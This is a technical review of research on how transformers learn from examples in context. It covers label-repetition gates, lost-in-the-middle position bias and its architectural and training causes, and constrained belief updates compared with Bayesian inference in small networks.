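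Kim reports a p-value of 0.033 for this correlation, but with eight task types it would be about 0.2. A p-value of 0.033 would require about 19 data points. The paper also attributes 72.7% of failures to recency, but this is 8 of 11 failures in one model, OPT-1.3B, and it includes answers copied from any wrong demonstration, not just the latest. Copying by count would also produce such errors. The paper also contradicts itself about whether models succeed more often with familiar or unfamiliar pairs.

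If recency is in fact weaker on familiar tasks, the difference may not require a separate mechanism. Suppose recency always adds 0.8 nats to the log-odds of the latest answer. Starting from even odds, this raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.69. If prior knowledge already favours that answer by 20 to 1, the probability rises only from 0.95 to 0.98. An experimenter who measured recency in probabilities would therefore find a much weaker effect on familiar tasks.

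Gao and Gao's results suggest that weak prior knowledge isn't enough to produce a recency effect in the answers. Qwen3-4B had no prior knowledge of the pairing because the labels were invented, yet it was neutral at twelve demonstrations and showed the opposite tendency at six. Kim used different and mostly older models, in which any opposing heads might differ in strength.

### How an error pattern led to the gate

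Gao and Gao found the gate by starting from the models' errors. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six.

Almost any way of learning from examples improves with more of them, so this rise is only weak evidence for a gate. A much more specific finding is that the model could retrieve a label that appeared only once, but only if the *other* labels in the prompt repeated. The direct evidence about the single label was the same whether or not the others repeated, so a mechanism that weighs each label's evidence separately would not produce this difference. The finding suggested that something about the prompt as a whole switches retrieval on.

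Qwen3-4B also made errors that confusing the classes would not explain. When four demonstrations all had different labels, it answered with one of those labels on only 10% of prompts, whereas a model that confused the classes would have given a wrong label from among them.

To test for a gate, Gao and Gao compared pairs of four-demonstration prompts that differed only in whether labels repeated. They took the average difference in activity at the final arrow as a candidate signal. Adding this signal to prompts without repeats lowered the sink's attention score, relative to the matching labels, by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three reader heads. Random signals of the same size changed it by at most 0.2 nats.

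Gao and Gao then removed the signal from the inputs of 20 readers and left it in place everywhere else. This eliminated a quarter to a third of the signal's effect on the answer. The signal therefore affects the answer partly through these readers, but Gao and Gao have not identified the other routes.

They also trained small transformers from scratch to find out why a gate would develop. When the demonstrations always predicted the answer, the networks used single examples as readily as repeated ones, and no gate formed. In another training set, the answers were unpredictable when labels didn't repeat. Four of five networks learned this task, and all four developed a gate. Their margins were about 9 nats when labels repeated and about 2 when they didn't.

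Failing to use a single clear example is a mistake on the experimenter's task, but it was the right policy for that training data. Gao and Gao suggest that pretrained models have a gate for a similar reason, since labels that never repeat are poor evidence that the prompt contains a consistent rule.

### Limits of the traced circuit

In Qwen3-4B, sixteen heads in the early layers detect repeated labels. Removing them lowered the gate signal from +18.3 to −0.3, which is only about half of the drop to its usual value without repeats, about −21. Gao and Gao don't know what accounts for the other half.

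The models also implement these steps differently. Llama-3.2-3B has a much weaker gate and answers with one of the labels on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen. Removing the repeat detectors moved the gate signal in the expected direction in all three models, but the answers clearly changed as predicted only in Qwen. The evidence that brakes cancel recency is also strongest in Qwen. In SmolLM3-3B, three heads carry most of the order effect. In Llama, Gao and Gao identified heads as brakes because removing them raised the margin, which doesn't show that those heads oppose recent labels.

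Their formula for the readers' attention breaks down on longer prompts. If n of the N labels match the new sentence, the share of a head's attention on the matching labels should be

n × a / (n × a + (N − n) + c)

Here a is the attention a matching label receives relative to a non-matching one, and c covers the sink and everything else. When both constants were fitted on prompts with 12 demonstrations, the formula's predicted shares for prompts with one demonstration per class had a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. At 18 demonstrations, the median errors were 0.15 and 0.13, and the predictions were too high for more than 90% of heads.

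The reason is that each head's total attention to matching labels stays nearly constant. One Qwen head gave them 0.18 of its attention when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine. If a were 1.5, the formula would predict a rise to 0.23. Gao and Gao can't yet explain why the total stays nearly constant. The balance between readers and brakes may differ in prompts much longer than the ones they studied.

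Their explanation of the brakes' purpose also failed a test. If the brakes exist to correct recency, further training on prompts with many demonstrations, where recency lowers accuracy, should strengthen them. Gao and Gao trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on such prompts and another on prompts with few demonstrations. Removing the brakes afterwards raised the margin by 1.32 nats in the first copy and 1.44 in the second, so the extra demonstrations made no clear difference. Training changed the readers instead, and removing them lowered the margin about three times as much as before in both copies. Training lasted only 400 steps, which may have been too few to change the brakes. The brakes might also have developed for another reason, such as suppressing copied words in ordinary text, and cancel the recency effect only as a by-product.

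## Poor use of the middle of long contexts

Gao and Gao found opposing order effects in prompts with about a dozen demonstrations. In prompts of thousands of tokens, language models in 2023 often had both primacy and recency effects. They used information best when it was near the beginning or the end, and often missed it in between. Researchers call this the *lost-in-the-middle* effect. People show a similar pattern when they memorise lists. There are at least five explanations for the effect in language models, some of which work only in combination.

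### The curve in 2023

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 passages from Wikipedia, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the most relevant passages a search system found that didn't contain it. Moving the passage with the answer doesn't change the correct answer, so any consistent effect of its position is a departure from optimal inference. The table shows accuracy with 20 passages, by the position of the one with the answer.

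| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages, which was better than it did when the answer was in the tenth passage. Given only the passage with the answer, it got 88.3%. The effect of the answer's position was much smaller in Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, at four or five percentage points. LongChat-13B had a strong primacy effect and little recency effect.

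Some primacy could be reasonable here, because a reader who expects search results to be listed from best to worst has a reason to trust the first passage more. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by shuffling the other passages and stating in the prompt that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer came first and rose slightly when it came later, but the U shape remained. A prior about search results therefore seems to explain only a small part of the effect, unless the statement had little effect on that prior, just as descriptions of the coin had little effect on the coin-flip models.

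In a simpler test, the models had to find a random string in a list of up to 300 pairs and return the string paired with it. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect. The accuracy of the 16K version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% when the pair was at the worst position in the list, but the model got every answer right when the prompt gave the string to look for before the list as well as after it. The causal mask could explain this, because it prevents a model from using the query while processing a list that comes before it. But repeating the question before the Wikipedia passages hardly changed the U-shaped curve, so this limitation can't be the main cause of that curve.

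Instruction tuning is not the cause either, because MPT-30B had a U-shaped curve both before and after it. Model size may matter, since Llama-2 with 7 billion weights favoured only late passages, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion favoured both early and late passages.

### How far the effect persists

Some newer models do not show the effect on simple retrieval. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer questions about a single fact wherever it appeared in a long document, even when the document nearly filled the model's *context window*, the most text it can process at once.

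Harder tasks give mixed results. *StepBench* (2026) gave models procedures with a missing or incorrect step. Gemini 3 Flash scored 81.5% when the missing step was in the middle, 77.0% when it was first and 74.8% when it was last, which is the reverse of a U. With an incorrect step, it scored 64.9% when that step was first and 77.0% when it was last. The procedures differed between positions, so the paper warns against inferring an attention mechanism from these scores. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) placed rules at five positions in files of instructions for coding agents. It found no sign of a U, though it could have missed a small one.

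The shape may also depend on how full the context window is. In *HELMET* (2024), which tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally favoured the most recent text, and in long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start. According to tianpan.co's *The Right-Edge Accuracy Drop* (2026), Veseli and colleagues found in 2025 that the primacy effect weakens once the input fills half of the window, and that only a recency effect remains beyond 80%.

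The models in these tests are at least a generation older than the best models of late 2026, but they already show that a transformer doesn't have to use the middle of a long context poorly. A good explanation must therefore account for both when the effect appears and when it disappears.

### Five explanations

The table shows what each proposed cause would do on its own.

| Cause | Expected effect | Change that should reduce it |
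|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | Favours early text, more so in deeper networks | Letting the text attend in both directions |
| Causal mask and residual connections | Favours both ends, even before training | Changing how much attention adds at each layer |
| Positional encoding that fades with distance | Favours late text | Removing the encoding |
| Demands of the training data | Favours the positions that training most often requires | Requiring every position equally |
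| Attention sinks | Favour the first tokens | Disrupting the heads that have sinks |

A *residual connection* adds a layer's output to its input at each position, so information can pass through the layer unchanged. Attention sinks appeared in the circuit that Gao and Gao traced, where idle heads attend to the first token.

*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) calls fading positional encodings the root cause of the lost-in-the-middle effect. They can't be the whole cause, because a preference for nearby text would make accuracy rise steadily as the relevant passage moved towards the end. But GPT-3.5-Turbo did best when that passage was furthest from the question.

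### Four tokens and two layers

A very small network shows how the architecture could favour both ends. Suppose there are four tokens and two layers, and each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. After the first layer, the fourth position contains a quarter of each token, so it has no bias. But the first position contains only token 1, the second is half token 1, and the third is one-third token 1. The second layer averages these positions, and token 1's share of the fourth position becomes

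(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.52

Only the fourth position contains any of token 4, so token 4's share is (1/4)/4, or 0.06.

We can add residual connections by having each position keep half of its content at each layer and take the other half from the average. A quarter of the fourth position's final content then comes from token 4 without passing through attention in either layer. Token 4's total share, including what arrives through attention, is 0.39. The table gives the shares in the last position, calculated with a formula from *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026).

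| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, no residual connections | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 layers, half from attention | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 6 layers, half from attention | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 24 layers, 5% from attention | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

The U shape depends on what share of its output each layer takes from attention. When the share is 50%, the U appears with two layers and is gone by six, but when it is 5%, the U is still there after 24 layers. So a causal mask and residual connections don't guarantee a U, and the argument needs a realistic value for that share.

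Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, analysed networks without residual connections. They proved that, under certain conditions, the first token's share approaches 1 as layers are added. They also considered a positional encoding that lowers attention scores by m for each token of distance. After t layers, influence is then greatest at a distance of about

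t / (e^m − 1)

With 24 layers and m = 0.1, this is about 228 tokens before the end. In a prompt of several thousand tokens, influence would rise to a single peak near the end and then fall, whereas a U has a peak at each end. The formula holds only up to constant factors, but it suggests that combining a causal mask, which favours the beginning, with a fading encoding, which favours the end, isn't enough to produce a U.

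### Influence before and after training

Chowdhury tested the structural account on an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, by measuring how strongly a small change to each of 2,048 input tokens affected the network's activity at the last position. The influence was U-shaped, and removing the model's rotary positional encoding made almost no difference (the curves with and without it had a rank correlation of 0.99). Influence can therefore be U-shaped without a fading positional encoding.

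The experiment doesn't support Chowdhury's further claim that people trying to flatten positional encodings misunderstand the cause. A rotary encoding rotates the vectors that determine attention scores by an angle that depends on position. In an untrained network these vectors point in random directions, and rotation leaves them random, so the encoding can't have a systematic effect. Once training gives the vectors meaningful directions, the rotation can have a systematic effect.

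The trained version of Qwen2-0.5B also had a U-shaped influence curve, but the ratio between the highest and lowest influence rose from about 100 before training to about 1,000 after it. Chowdhury interprets this as a failure of standard training to overcome the initial bias, but because the ratio grew tenfold, training must have added to the bias or reshaped it. One likely reason is that the next word in ordinary text depends most on the words just before it, which would reward any network for favouring recent tokens. The trained network had also learned to respond to content. When the input joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, influence spiked at the boundaries between excerpts.

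Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, compared the structural account with ten pretrained models. They measured how much each layer takes from attention, then combined the layers to predict each token's influence. They scored the predictions by how far the predicted influence would have to move, on average, to match the measured curve. Over 30 combinations of model and text, this distance was 0.62 of the sequence length without residual connections, 0.60 with equal mixing and 0.09 with the measured mixing. Equal mixing predicted poorly, as the small example would lead us to expect in deep networks.

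This is good evidence that the mixing matters, but it only partly tests the architecture alone, because the mixing came from trained networks. For models with rotary encodings, the predictions also used attention patterns averaged over real text. A stronger test changed how much the attention layers contribute. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in primacy and recency in all 24 comparisons across six models.

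*Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (2026) derives a U-shaped curve from a different combination, in which later tokens repeatedly reuse early ones while the positional encoding favours recent ones. So residual connections and positional encodings can both explain the recency effect, and we can't tell from the shape of the curve which is responsible.

### Influence is not accuracy

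Liu and colleagues measured how often models answered correctly, while the structural theories predict how much each token influences the last position. These two measures differ in an untrained network. Its influence curve is U-shaped, but its accuracy is equally poor wherever the answer is, because it can't answer questions at all.

A trained network can also retrieve a token from a position with little average influence. In a prompt of 2,048 tokens, attention spread evenly gives each token a weight of about 0.0005. If a head's score for the relevant token is 10 nats higher than for every other token, that token gets 91% of the attention. A model with enough such heads could answer perfectly from information in the middle, even if middle positions had far less average influence than the ends. Influence may still affect what a model learns. Chowdhury argues that middle positions receive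 weaker training signals for the same structural reason, which would make good retrieval from the middle harder to learn. Both Chowdhury and Herasimchyk and colleagues say they have not shown a link between influence and accuracy.

### What training demands

Researchers can test the role of training data by choosing what a network has to remember. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion weights from scratch on two memory tasks from psychology, using lists of 64 words. In *free recall*, the model has to return every word in any order, so all positions matter equally. In *running span*, it has to return the last n words, with n chosen at random from 1 to 7, so it always needs the last word but needs the seventh from the end in only one trial out of seven.

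Networks trained on free recall got nearly every word right but tended to begin their answers with words from the start of the list. Those trained on running span showed a recency effect. When Salvatore and colleagues trained GPT-2 on both tasks together, its accuracy became U-shaped across the list. Llama stayed almost perfect but began its answers from both ends of the list, a change not visible in its accuracy alone.

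The combined task requires the last seven words more often, which directly explains the recency effect. But it requires the first word no more often than the thirtieth, so the primacy effect must have another cause. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that it comes from processing the list in order. They found similar results on a task closer to ordinary language modelling, in which the networks had to continue a sequence from a few of its symbols. Accuracy was U-shaped when training combined questions about all positions with questions mostly about late ones.

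Wu and colleagues also varied the data given to small attention-only networks that had to find the label of one of eight items. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere, deeper networks increasingly favoured early items, and fading positional encodings reduced this preference. When the answer was always first or last, networks with positional encodings developed a U-shaped accuracy curve. Networks with a causal mask but no encoding learned to favour only the beginning, while networks with neither a causal mask nor an encoding didn't develop this preference. Comparing the last two kinds of network is especially useful because they differ only in the mask.

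The two experiments produced a U-shaped curve from different kinds of training data. Wu and colleagues found one only when the data favoured both ends of the context, while GPT-2 developed one when its tasks drew evenly on the whole context and placed extra demands on the end. These results don't directly conflict, because GPT-2 is much deeper than Wu and colleagues' network, has residual connections that theirs lacks, and was trained on different tasks.

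Other researchers have reduced the effect in language models by changing the training data but not the architecture. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained Mistral-7B on questions about short segments of about 128 tokens within contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. This greatly reduced the drop in performance in the middle. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed the model Hunyuan-A13B through further training on long texts. At first, the model gave correct answers much lower probabilities when the relevant text was between 30% and 80% of the way through the context, but this gap shrank as training continued.

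These results show that the loss can be avoided with this architecture. They are weaker evidence that the original training data caused it, because training can also correct a bias that came from the architecture.

### Disrupting the attention sinks

In the four-token example, every position attends equally to all the tokens it can reach, so there is no attention sink. The first token still has the most influence in the network without residual connections. Chowdhury describes this structural primacy as the true origin of attention sinks, but the two are different. A sink occurs within a single layer when a head attends much more to one token than to the others, while structural primacy builds up over several layers even when every head attends equally to the tokens it can reach.

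Salvatore and colleagues looked for layers whose heads gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average, then disrupted attention throughout those layers. Free recall got worse across the list, most of all for the first word. Performance on running span didn't change significantly. On the combined task, the U-shaped curve disappeared for both GPT-2 models, while Llama got worse only near the beginning.

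Disrupting whole layers also removes anything else those layers do, which could explain the losses across the list. A control partly addresses this objection, because disrupting attention at other positions harmed recall only locally. The evidence therefore favours a role for sinks in primacy, at least in these networks. It is weaker for the sequence task, where disrupting the sinks had no significant effect on Llama when training had covered all positions evenly.

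*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on a model with 15 billion weights, in which a gate that lets attention heads output nothing reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Another test is whether such a change to the architecture also removes much of the primacy, as it should if sinks are the main cause of position effects.

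Rizwan and colleagues compared four networks of about a million weights with different kinds of attention. The strength of the attention sinks and the size of the position effects varied independently. Changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink from one architecture, so a causal mask does not force a sink to form. However, the gate did not have its known effect in networks this small, so these results may not apply to larger ones.

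### Similar curves without causal attention

Primacy can also arise without causal attention. Salvatore and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates a running state, on free recall, and it showed a strong primacy effect. T5, a transformer whose encoder lets all the words attend to each other in both directions, recalled every position about equally well and was equally likely to start its recall at any of them. This suggests that primacy comes from processing the list in order, whether or not the network uses attention. However, the two networks differ in much more than the direction of processing, so another difference could explain the result.

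Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, found U-shaped recall in Mamba, a language model that keeps a fixed-size state instead of using attention. They gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Todd", followed by a question such as "Mike likes". The model best recalled statements near the beginning and end of the list. Mamba has no causal mask, attention sinks or attention scores that could fade with distance.

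Mamba multiplies its state by learned factors at each token, so older information fades, as in a leaky counter. To test whether this fading causes the recency effect, Airlangga and colleagues inserted random tokens between the list and the question. Recall fell across the whole list, but most for the latest statements, as expected if those statements had been easier to recall because they had had less time to fade.

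The experiment on primacy focused on parts of the state that fade very slowly. Disrupting these at the first statement sharply reduced recall of it, while disrupting the same number of random parts had little effect. The slow parts therefore carry the first statement, but the test doesn't show why they retain it better than statements in the middle. The starting state is normally all zeros. Filling it with random values in one layer improved recall in the middle and flattened the curve, so an empty state may give the first statements an advantage because nothing already stored interferes with them.

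Attention in both directions may contribute to T5's even recall, but the results for Flan-UL2, another encoder-decoder model, show that it isn't enough to prevent the effect. Liu and colleagues found that when the prompt was within the 2,048 tokens used in training, Flan-UL2's accuracy differed by only 1.9 percentage points between its best and worst positions. On longer prompts, its accuracy became U-shaped, even though its encoder has no causal mask. The structural theories don't cover this case, and the most likely explanation is that the model had not learned to use text at those distances.

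For causal transformers, the evidence best supports a combination of causes. The causal mask gives early tokens more routes to the output, and residual connections preserve the latest ones. Positional encodings can strengthen recency, and attention sinks probably strengthen primacy in some networks. Training then determines how much this bias affects the answers, which would explain why the effect can be strong in one model and absent from simple retrieval in another. It is still unknown how much each cause affects a large language model's accuracy, because the cleanest experiments used small networks or measured only influence, not accuracy.

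### Loss from length itself

Models can also do worse as the prompt gets longer, wherever the relevant information is, possibly because attention is spread over more tokens. In the earlier example, a lead of 10 nats gave the relevant token 91% of the attention among 2,048 tokens. Among a million tokens, the same lead gives it only 2%. This loss is the same at every position, so it would lower the whole accuracy curve without making it U-shaped.

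Recent models still lose accuracy as their input gets longer, so a model that passes a test of position can still fail a test of length. The company Chroma tested 18 models in 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and concluded that performance becomes "increasingly unreliable as input length grows" (quoted in the notes in *long context*). *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared models with million-token windows and found that the decline differed between providers and was more noticeable in Gemini and GPT models.

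Separating the two requires varying both, as Liu and colleagues did. The table shows the accuracy of the 16K version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. The middle column is for the fifth of 10 passages, the tenth of 20 and the fifteenth of 30.

| Number of passages | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.9% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 75.7% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| 30 | 73.4% | 50.9% | 63.7% |

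Tripling the number of passages lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points in the middle and 3.5 at the beginning, but raised it slightly at the end. A uniform loss of attention would not produce this pattern. An experimenter who saw only the average decline of about four points might attribute it to length alone. The longer prompts also contained more misleading passages, which could lower accuracy even if length had no effect.

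The middle of a longer prompt is also further from both ends, so some of the apparent effect of length may be due to distance. When the right passage was always the sixth from the end, accuracy was 61.0% with 10 passages, 55.4% with 20 and 54.9% with 30. Going from 20 to 30 passages lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points at that distance from the question, compared with 3.2 points in the middle.

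## Errors predicted from the architecture and checked inside the network

The structural theories of position bias predict how strongly each token influences the output, but not what the network computes from it. If the network is small enough and the task simple enough, researchers can also derive the computation. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what inference a single attention layer could do on a simple random process and how it would differ from Bayes' rule. They then looked for that difference inside trained transformers.

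### Tracking a hidden state

The process, called Mess3, is a hidden Markov model with three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and otherwise stays where it is. The resulting state then emits its own letter (a for A, and so on) with probability α, and otherwise emits one of the other two. In the examples below, x is 0.15 and α is 0.6, so the process stays in the same state 70% of the time and emits each of the other two letters with probability 0.2.

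An observer who sees only the letters needs to keep track of a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. It starts at 1/3 for each state, and a first letter of a changes it to (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). If the next letter is also a, Bayes' rule takes three steps:

1. Allow for a move, which gives (0.48, 0.26, 0.26).
2. Multiply by each state's probability of emitting a, which gives (0.288, 0.052, 0.052).
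3. Rescale to add up to 1, which gives (0.735, 0.133, 0.133).

Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal pattern called the *belief-state geometry* of the process. Adam Shai and colleagues found in 2024 that transformers trained to predict the next letter contain this pattern in their activations.

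### What one attention layer can compute

A single attention layer can't follow these steps. Updating the belief at the tenth letter by Bayes' rule requires the finished belief at the ninth, which requires the one at the eighth, and so on. But a layer processes every position at once, so a head at the tenth position can use only the letters and their positions. The head also adds up the information it copies, while Bayes' rule requires multiplication.

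Piotrowski and colleagues therefore asked what a sum could achieve. Their *constrained belief update* starts from the prior and adds a correction for each letter, calculated as if that letter were the only one:

belief = prior + Σ [P(state now | this letter alone) − prior]

Older letters are weaker evidence about the current state. Each possible move shrinks a belief's distance from 1/3 by a factor of 1 − 3x, so the correction for a letter n steps back is

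(1 − 3x)ⁿ × [P(state | letter) − prior]

With x = 0.15, the latest letter has a weight of 1, and the three before it, going backwards, have weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. A head can produce these weights if its attention fades at the same rate as they do. The table compares the constrained update with exact Bayes.

| Letters seen | P(A), exact | P(A), constrained |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.600 | 0.600 |
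| a, a | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| a, a, a | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| b, a | 0.513 | 0.527 |
| a, c | 0.316 | 0.347 |
| b, c | 0.171 | 0.127 |
| a, repeated indefinitely | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The constrained update and Bayes' rule agree after one letter because there is nothing yet to combine. After that, the constrained update overcounts repeated letters and ignores interactions between letters. Changing the first letter from b to a raises the update's probability of A by 0.220 whatever the second letter is. Under Bayes' rule, the same change raises the probability by 0.222 if the second letter is a but only 0.145 if it is c. When the letters are more informative, the constrained update's sum may not be a valid probability. With α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, two a's would give A a value of 1.29.

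### Inside the trained networks

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate one-layer transformer for each of many settings of α and x, then recorded its activations on every possible sequence of up to ten letters. Attention hardly depended on which letters were in the sequence, and it faded with distance at close to the predicted rate. The vectors that the head copied pointed towards the corners of a triangle, one corner for each letter. The first letter's vector was shorter, which the theory had also predicted because that letter receives extra attention.

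After the attention layer, the activations formed a fractal that closely matched the constrained update when α was between 0.2 and 0.6. The match gradually got worse outside this range. This may be because, for x = 0.15, the constrained update always gives valid probabilities only if α is between about 0.18 and 0.63. The paper doesn't suggest this explanation, and the limits change with x.

The feedforward layer then transformed this fractal into the exact belief-state geometry. The departure from Bayesian inference therefore occurs halfway through the network and has largely disappeared by the output. An experimenter who studied only the network's predictions would have found them close to optimal and had no reason to suspect a constrained update.

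The theory predicts that networks with one attention head will make a visible error when x is above 1/3. At x = 0.5, for example, the process never stays in the same state, so a letter a is evidence for A now but against A at the next step. The factor 1 − 3x is then −0.5, so the weights alternate between positive and negative. One head can't reproduce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head did predict worse in this range and had an incomplete geometry. In networks with two heads, one head covered the even distances and the other the odd ones, and they copied vectors pointing in opposite directions. Extra heads might improve a network for many reasons, but few other theories would predict this division of labour or the value of x at which it becomes necessary.

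### What was predicted and what it excludes

Some of this agreement was not predicted in advance. Piotrowski and colleagues first noticed that attention faded at a rate of about 1 − 3x, and then adopted the constrained update as a working assumption. From it they derived the directions and lengths of the copied vectors, the form of the input embeddings and the need for a second head. They don't say which of these they had seen before deriving them.

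They also took some quantities from the trained networks. The predicted vector lengths depend on measured attention weights, and the comparison allows any linear map between the activations and the triangle. They could not explain why the embeddings at the first two positions had the opposite sign to the prediction, and they did not derive how the feedforward layer corrects the beliefs.

The fading rate, however, is not adjustable, because the process determines it. Suppose a rival theory is only that attention fades, with every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. A measured rate within 0.05 of the predicted one would have a probability of 0.1 under the rival and nearly 1 under the constrained update, a likelihood ratio of about 10, or 2.3 nats. The first match shouldn't count as evidence, since it suggested the formula, but matches at other values of x should. In the coin-flip experiments,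 by contrast, researchers fitted a separate discount factor to each language model, so no rate could have contradicted the theory.

A more specific alternative explanation is that the attention layer learns the best possible weighted sum of past letters. That sum would include smaller corrections for older letters, to avoid counting the same evidence twice. For α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, I calculate that the weights would fade by a factor of 0.47 per step instead of 0.55. After five steps the two predictions differ by more than a factor of two, so attention patterns can distinguish them. The reported patterns fit 0.55 better, though Piotrowski and colleagues present the match mainly in plots and didn't test this alternative.

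The final geometry is much weaker evidence than the attention pattern. In Mess3, the probability that the next letter is a equals 0.26 + 0.22 × P(A), with matching formulas for b and c, so the next-letter probabilities determine the belief state. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that no linear readout of the activations can therefore show whether a network trained on Mess3 represents beliefs or just the predictions it has to make anyway.

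### Comparing architectures on exact posteriors

If the architecture determines the approximation, different architectures should make different errors on the same problem. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tested this on tasks where the exact posterior is known and there are too many possible cases to memorise.

In the pairing task, each of 20 inputs is paired with a different one of 20 outputs, and the network receives the pairs one at a time. After 15 pairs, the next output is equally likely to be any of the remaining five, so the correct uncertainty is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In the hidden-state task, every sequence comes from a new five-state hidden Markov model, and the prompt starts with that model's probabilities. For both tasks, the error is the average difference between the uncertainty in the network's prediction and the exact uncertainty.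 In a third task, the network receives 16 random pairs and then has to produce the partner of a given item.

The researchers compared transformers and Mamba with an LSTM and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An LSTM is a recurrent network that uses learned gates to update a stored state. An MLP is a plain feedforward network, and here it received the whole sequence at once.

| Architecture | Pairing, error in bits | Hidden state, error in bits | Recall accuracy |
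|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference has three separable parts: accumulating evidence about something fixed, carrying a belief forward while the hidden state changes, and retrieving a stored item by its content. They say transformers can do all three, Mamba is weak at retrieval, LSTMs can only accumulate evidence, and MLPs can do none of them. The activations partly fit this account. On the hidden-state task, 92.3% of the variation in the LSTM's final layer lay along one direction that was almost unrelated to the correct uncertainty, while Mamba's activations formed five clusters, one per hidden state.

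The pattern of failures is informative because the tasks require different things. Near-perfect scores are less informative, since a network can solve the pairing task exactly by spreading its probability over the outputs it hasn't seen yet, without representing any of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings.

The LSTM's failure also has more than one explanation. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) found that LSTMs learned belief-state geometry about as faithfully as transformers. In Hu, Liu and Jin (2024), *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, simple recurrent networks trained faster than transformers and had lower errors on every hidden Markov model tested. Those networks could learn the probabilities of one fixed process during training, whereas Agarwal's LSTM had to read new ones from each prompt. It may therefore have been able to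 carry a belief forward but unable to use the probabilities in the prompt. Training it on a single fixed process under otherwise identical conditions would help settle this. Agarwal and colleagues limit their conclusion to what the LSTM learned under their training procedure.

Training details may matter more than the architecture. The paper reports a second transformer whose error on the hidden-state task was 0.000075 bits, about 650 times lower than that of the transformer in the table. The LSTM and the transformer in the table differ by only a factor of eight. The paper attributes the difference between the two transformers to one being smaller and the other being optimised for the task, but they are nearly the same size, at 2.7 million and 2.68 million weights.

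For the same task, the paper reports an average KL divergence from the exact posterior of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018. Either would be a small error, but they can't both be right, because an average KL divergence that small limits the average total variation distance to about 0.007.

Testing a transformer on longer sequences than it was trained on gives a better idea of its algorithm. The more accurate transformer was trained on 20 predictions per sequence. Its average error rose to 0.0125 bits over 30 predictions and 0.0288 over 50. The causal mask leaves the first 20 predictions unchanged, so the next ten must have had an average error of about 0.037 bits, 500 times that of the first 20. Agarwal and colleagues consider the smooth growth in error strong evidence of a recursive update that works at any position. An exact recursion wouldn't lose accuracy like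 this, though the network's untrained codes for later positions could have disrupted one.

They also trained a version of the transformer without attention in its top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits over 20 predictions but 1.79 bits over 50, far worse than the MLP's. The two transformers performed almost identically at the lengths used in training but very differently at longer ones, so testing outside the training range can reveal differences between models that are not apparent within it.

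### How depth changes the approximation

More layers relax the restriction that produced the constrained update. An exact belief after four letters depends on a product of four matrices, one per letter. The network can group these matrices in any way that preserves their order. One layer can combine neighbouring pairs and the next can combine the results, so three layers are enough for eight letters. Hu and colleagues proved that a transformer with L layers can represent any hidden Markov model on sequences up to 2ᴸ letters long.

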